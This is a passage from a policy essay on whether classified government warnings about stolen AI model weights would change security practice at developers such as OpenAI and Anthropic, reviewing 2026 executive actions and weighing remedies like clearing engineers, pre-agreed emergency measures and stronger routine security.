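OpenAI dismissed the engineer after his arrest, but it is harder to show that the device changed the company's practice. The reassignment of engineers and OpenAI's training sessions on espionage both came before anyone found the device. In those sessions, staff hear about a spy who took a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. OpenAI did announce that it was planning its "next internal security sprint", but only after Reuters asked for comment on its article about employees' complaints.

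None of these accounts mentions a government warning, classified or otherwise, that someone had stolen model weights. A developer may still have received one, because a case may be public elsewhere, and both the agency and the company would have reasons to keep it secret. But the known changes at OpenAI and Anthropic aren't evidence that classified warnings work. Staff at those companies could read about the break-ins in the news, while the engineers in the Ohio example would have no such reports.

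### Testing the five premises

A warning drawn from a thief's own server will usually come after the thief has copied something, and fixing the breach won't recover the stolen weights. Amodei estimated that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a warning took five months to arrive, as one did in GAO's 2023 audit, a Chinese thief would already have had the model for five months of a lead that might last only six. The company could still use the warning to keep the same intruder away from its next model, which is useful because developers train new models often.

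A warning needs to reach someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI has had a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, since October 2024, but a product executive reassigned the engineers in August. An agency that briefed only the security chief would have to hope that the product executive would release those engineers without being told why. The chief's standing authority to shut down a server wouldn't help much, because it doesn't include authority over a quarter of another department's staff.

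The optimistic argument is strongest on whether a security chief can turn a classified warning into instructions that uncleared staff are permitted to receive. RAND published its priority measures in 2024, so the chief can order any of them and truthfully cite RAND. For example, an order to move every copy of the model weights to a few monitored systems would not reveal that the NSA has read a foreign server.

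Disruptive measures are harder to explain. According to Rosen, defending against a state would require isolating systems from outside networks and controlling suppliers more tightly, which could slow the development of new models. A manager asked to accept that in the middle of a training run will want to know why it can't wait until the run is over, and won't find the reason in a report from 2024.

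Engineers who carry out the instructions may later reopen a closed connection if they are used to modifying shared tools for their own convenience. Both companies have also tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff, and some engineers will resent new limits on what they can see. But engineers have also heard plenty about espionage. Someone who knows the story of the spy at the playground doesn't need a secret briefing to believe that a foreign state wants the weights. The chief can therefore give them a true general reason for most repairs. The employees Adams and Sasse studied in the 1990s mostly lacked such a reason.

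The premise that companies will act on warnings despite pressure to ship products is the most likely to fail. Security experts attributed Anthropic's and OpenAI's weak defences to cost, competition and too little government involvement, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Reuters noted that extra security could also complicate both companies' plans to go public.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence on the other side. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses about as much work as a 12-week delay would have then.

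But Amodei chose the delay himself, defended it in an essay of more than 4,000 words, and used it to call for rules that would also bind his competitors. A security chief with a classified warning would have to ask for a similar sacrifice without being able to defend it. The restricted clusters are also more likely than a temporary delay to become a lasting change, since Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

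The premises hold best for quick, cheap repairs. A warning could well get a company to replace the credentials for its weight store, as in the Ohio example. It is much less likely to move a company from level 3 to level 4, which would take far more time and money and the agreement of people who aren't cleared to hear the warning.

### Executive Order 14409 and what followed

In June 2026 the government began to build closer links with AI developers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It required officials to create three arrangements that affect AI developers:

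- a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with officials sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate";
- a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners;
- a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

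The order sets no procedure for warning a developer about an intruder. The assessments concern what a model can do to other people's computers, and a developer could receive one without learning that someone had copied the model. Still, officials who share classified assessments have to find people at the company who are allowed to receive them and a place to discuss them. They could deliver a warning to the same people in the same place.

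The clearinghouse could also help if a thief got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software. NSA might report the flaw to the clearinghouse, which would distribute a fix to every user. The developer's engineers would install the fix without learning that anyone had used the flaw against them. This would close the way in but wouldn't prompt anyone to look for an intruder who was already inside.

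The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified several weaknesses. Major developers may decline to take part. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse. Collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems may also attract attackers and could create another target for theft, which the plan is partly meant to prevent.

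The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, addresses the problem more directly. It gave agencies 120 days to form the partnerships with AI companies described earlier. These may include sharing threat intelligence and providing technical support like that given to defence contractors. That support could give AI developers something like the help that contractors get through their classified network.

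The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as its rule that no company may be able to switch off an AI system the armed forces depend on. But agencies can make exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include sharing threat intelligence. An agency in a dispute with a developer could therefore keep an arrangement for sending it warnings.

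The 120 days ended in early October, but outsiders can't easily tell what has come of these plans. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework in August and had not published it by September. Officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The framework could contain a procedure for intrusion warnings, although its known purpose is to evaluate models.

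In July the government also announced Gold Eagle, a joint initiative with companies to detect and respond to cyber threats (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing CNBC). The same month, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a dedicated AI threat fusion centre, similar to the earlier idea of a Critical Infrastructure Command Center.

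On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). It has 120 days to report, until early February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter covers how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

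So far the task force has concentrated on getting information from companies to the government. Clayton called incident reporting a central priority, mainly because AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). At a later meeting, task force members discussed how to persuade banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information, but the administration announced no mandatory rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

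Clayton is nevertheless unusually well placed to improve warnings. As Director of National Intelligence, he controls access to compartmented intelligence and settles disputes between agencies over tear-lines. Without a new law, he could ask the agencies to treat theft of model weights as urgent, which would give them 24 hours to answer a request for a tear-line.

### Three remedies

A developer that wants to depend less on luck can get clearances for more of its security engineers, agree on emergency measures in advance, or improve its ordinary security so that it needs warnings less.

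| Remedy | What it improves | Likely time | Use if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear more security engineers | More people can hear the warning, check it and plan the repair | Most of a year | Little |
| Agree on emergency measures | The chief can act quickly without explaining | Weeks | Some, for intrusions the company finds itself |
| Raise ordinary security | A thief finds it harder to get in or take much | About a year for RAND's priorities, perhaps five for the top level | A great deal |

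#### Clearing more security engineers

With three or four cleared engineers, a company could check the security chief's memory of a briefing and plan the repair with people who understand the weight store. Arnold (2025) goes much further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposing federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the most dangerous models, and a new classification system that treats those models and the methods of building them as state secrets. This would remove most of the difficulty in the Ohio example, because the engineers who ran the store would need clearances for their ordinary jobs.

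The strongest objection is that the people who know the systems best may be unable to get clearances. Many AI researchers are foreign, and a non-citizen can't receive intelligence information even with a limited access authorisation. If Arnold's rule applied to everyone who works on a leading model, a company could lose much of its staff while trying to protect their work from theft. Those who left might take what they knew to a competitor abroad.

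This objection is persuasive against clearing everyone, but a company needs only enough cleared engineers to understand the warning and write good instructions for the repair, which their uncleared colleagues can carry out. Clearing only a few people is also consistent with the rule against building up a reserve of cleared staff. The company has to start the clearance process before a theft, because a clearance granted eight months after the warning is of little use.

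Clearing more engineers also does not help persuade the uncleared managers who decide between security and speed. If four engineers knew about a theft instead of one, the product executive at OpenAI would still have to take staff off product work without hearing the evidence.

#### Agreeing on emergency measures in advance

Under this plan, the chief executive, the heads of product and research, and the security chief would agree on a short list of measures before any warning came. The security chief could then order any of them for a fixed time without giving a reason. The list for the company in the Ohio example might include stopping all transfers out of the weight store for 48 hours, replacing every credential, and borrowing 30 engineers from other teams for two weeks. If FBI and NSA officials reviewed the list beforehand, they could say which measures might expose a source.

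According to Arnold, a bill proposed in 2025 would have NSA's AI Security Center do some of this work by writing a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems, including contingency plans. If several developers used the playbook, each would have better cover for acting on a warning, since an outsider who saw one company follow it could not be sure why.

The strongest objection is that executives may not honour the agreement when it would set their company back. It would let one employee interrupt work on which the company's lead depends, on evidence the executives may never see. They might take that power away if the first emergency turned up no sign of an intruder, which could easily happen if the warning was wrong or the intruder had deleted his traces. Even if the evidence had been good, the chief couldn't explain that to them.

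The company can make the arrangement more durable by limiting it. A two-day halt is about a twentieth of the six weeks that Anthropic gave up voluntarily. The agreement might allow two such halts a year and require the chief executive's approval for any longer one. After each halt, a cleared outsider or an agency official could tell the chief executive whether the evidence had justified it, without revealing the evidence. The agency would have to permit that assessment.

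The chief should also use the same measures for break-ins that are public or that the company found itself. If OpenAI had used such a plan after the Hacktron break-in, its staff would have learned how it worked, and using it again later would not have pointed so clearly to a classified warning.

Advance agreement makes two of the five premises in particular more likely to hold, because the chief already has authority and permitted instructions. In the earlier calculation, raising those two from 80% to 95% would increase the chance that a warning changed practice from 33% to 46%. That is a large improvement for a few meetings and a written policy, although the company would still easily forget the change unless someone made it permanent.

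#### Raising ordinary security

RAND's priority measures would have hindered the thief in the Ohio example whether or not NSA had noticed him. If only a few monitored systems had held the weights and fewer accounts could open them, he would have had fewer passwords to steal, and someone might have noticed 400 gigabytes leaving. These measures also help against criminals and dishonest employees, about whom an intelligence agency may know nothing. Companies can also explain the full reason for them to engineers without clearances.

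Competition may discourage companies from acting on such warnings. A company that isolates its systems will probably develop models more slowly and may lose customers to one that doesn't. It may also lose the lead that made its weights worth stealing. Even isolated systems could be vulnerable to the most determined states, so the company would still need warnings about them. Isolating systems voluntarily is hardest for a company whose nearest competitor is only a few months behind.

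The objection is weak for the easier measures. Letting fewer people use the weights doesn't slow a training run by much, and RAND thought most of its priorities would take only about a year. A company can also benefit from measures that don't stop every state. A thief who needs six months instead of one leaves more evidence and gives the government more time to notice and warn the company.

The objection is hard to answer for the expensive measures as long as each company decides alone. Anne Neuberger, the former White House official who arranged the pipeline briefings, said AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Amodei has proposed that developers assess their security before training a new leading model, and that regulators be able to block training when the risk is unacceptable. A common rule would make all the American companies bear the cost, but not their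 Chinese competitors. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

#### Which to do first

Emergency measures should come first because they are quick and cheap, and the company can use them the day a warning arrives. Ordinary security deserves most of the money because it is the only one of the three remedies that protects the weights when the government is unaware of a threat or can't disclose it. It is worth starting the clearance process for three or four people at the same time, since clearances take a long time and someone has to be able to receive the warning.

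A company that can afford either ordinary security or cleared staff, but not both, should choose ordinary security. The exception would be a developer that had already done most of what RAND recommends and was facing a state's highest-priority operations. It would gain more from a brief warning about where the intruder was than from another year of routine improvements, and it would need cleared staff to receive that warning.
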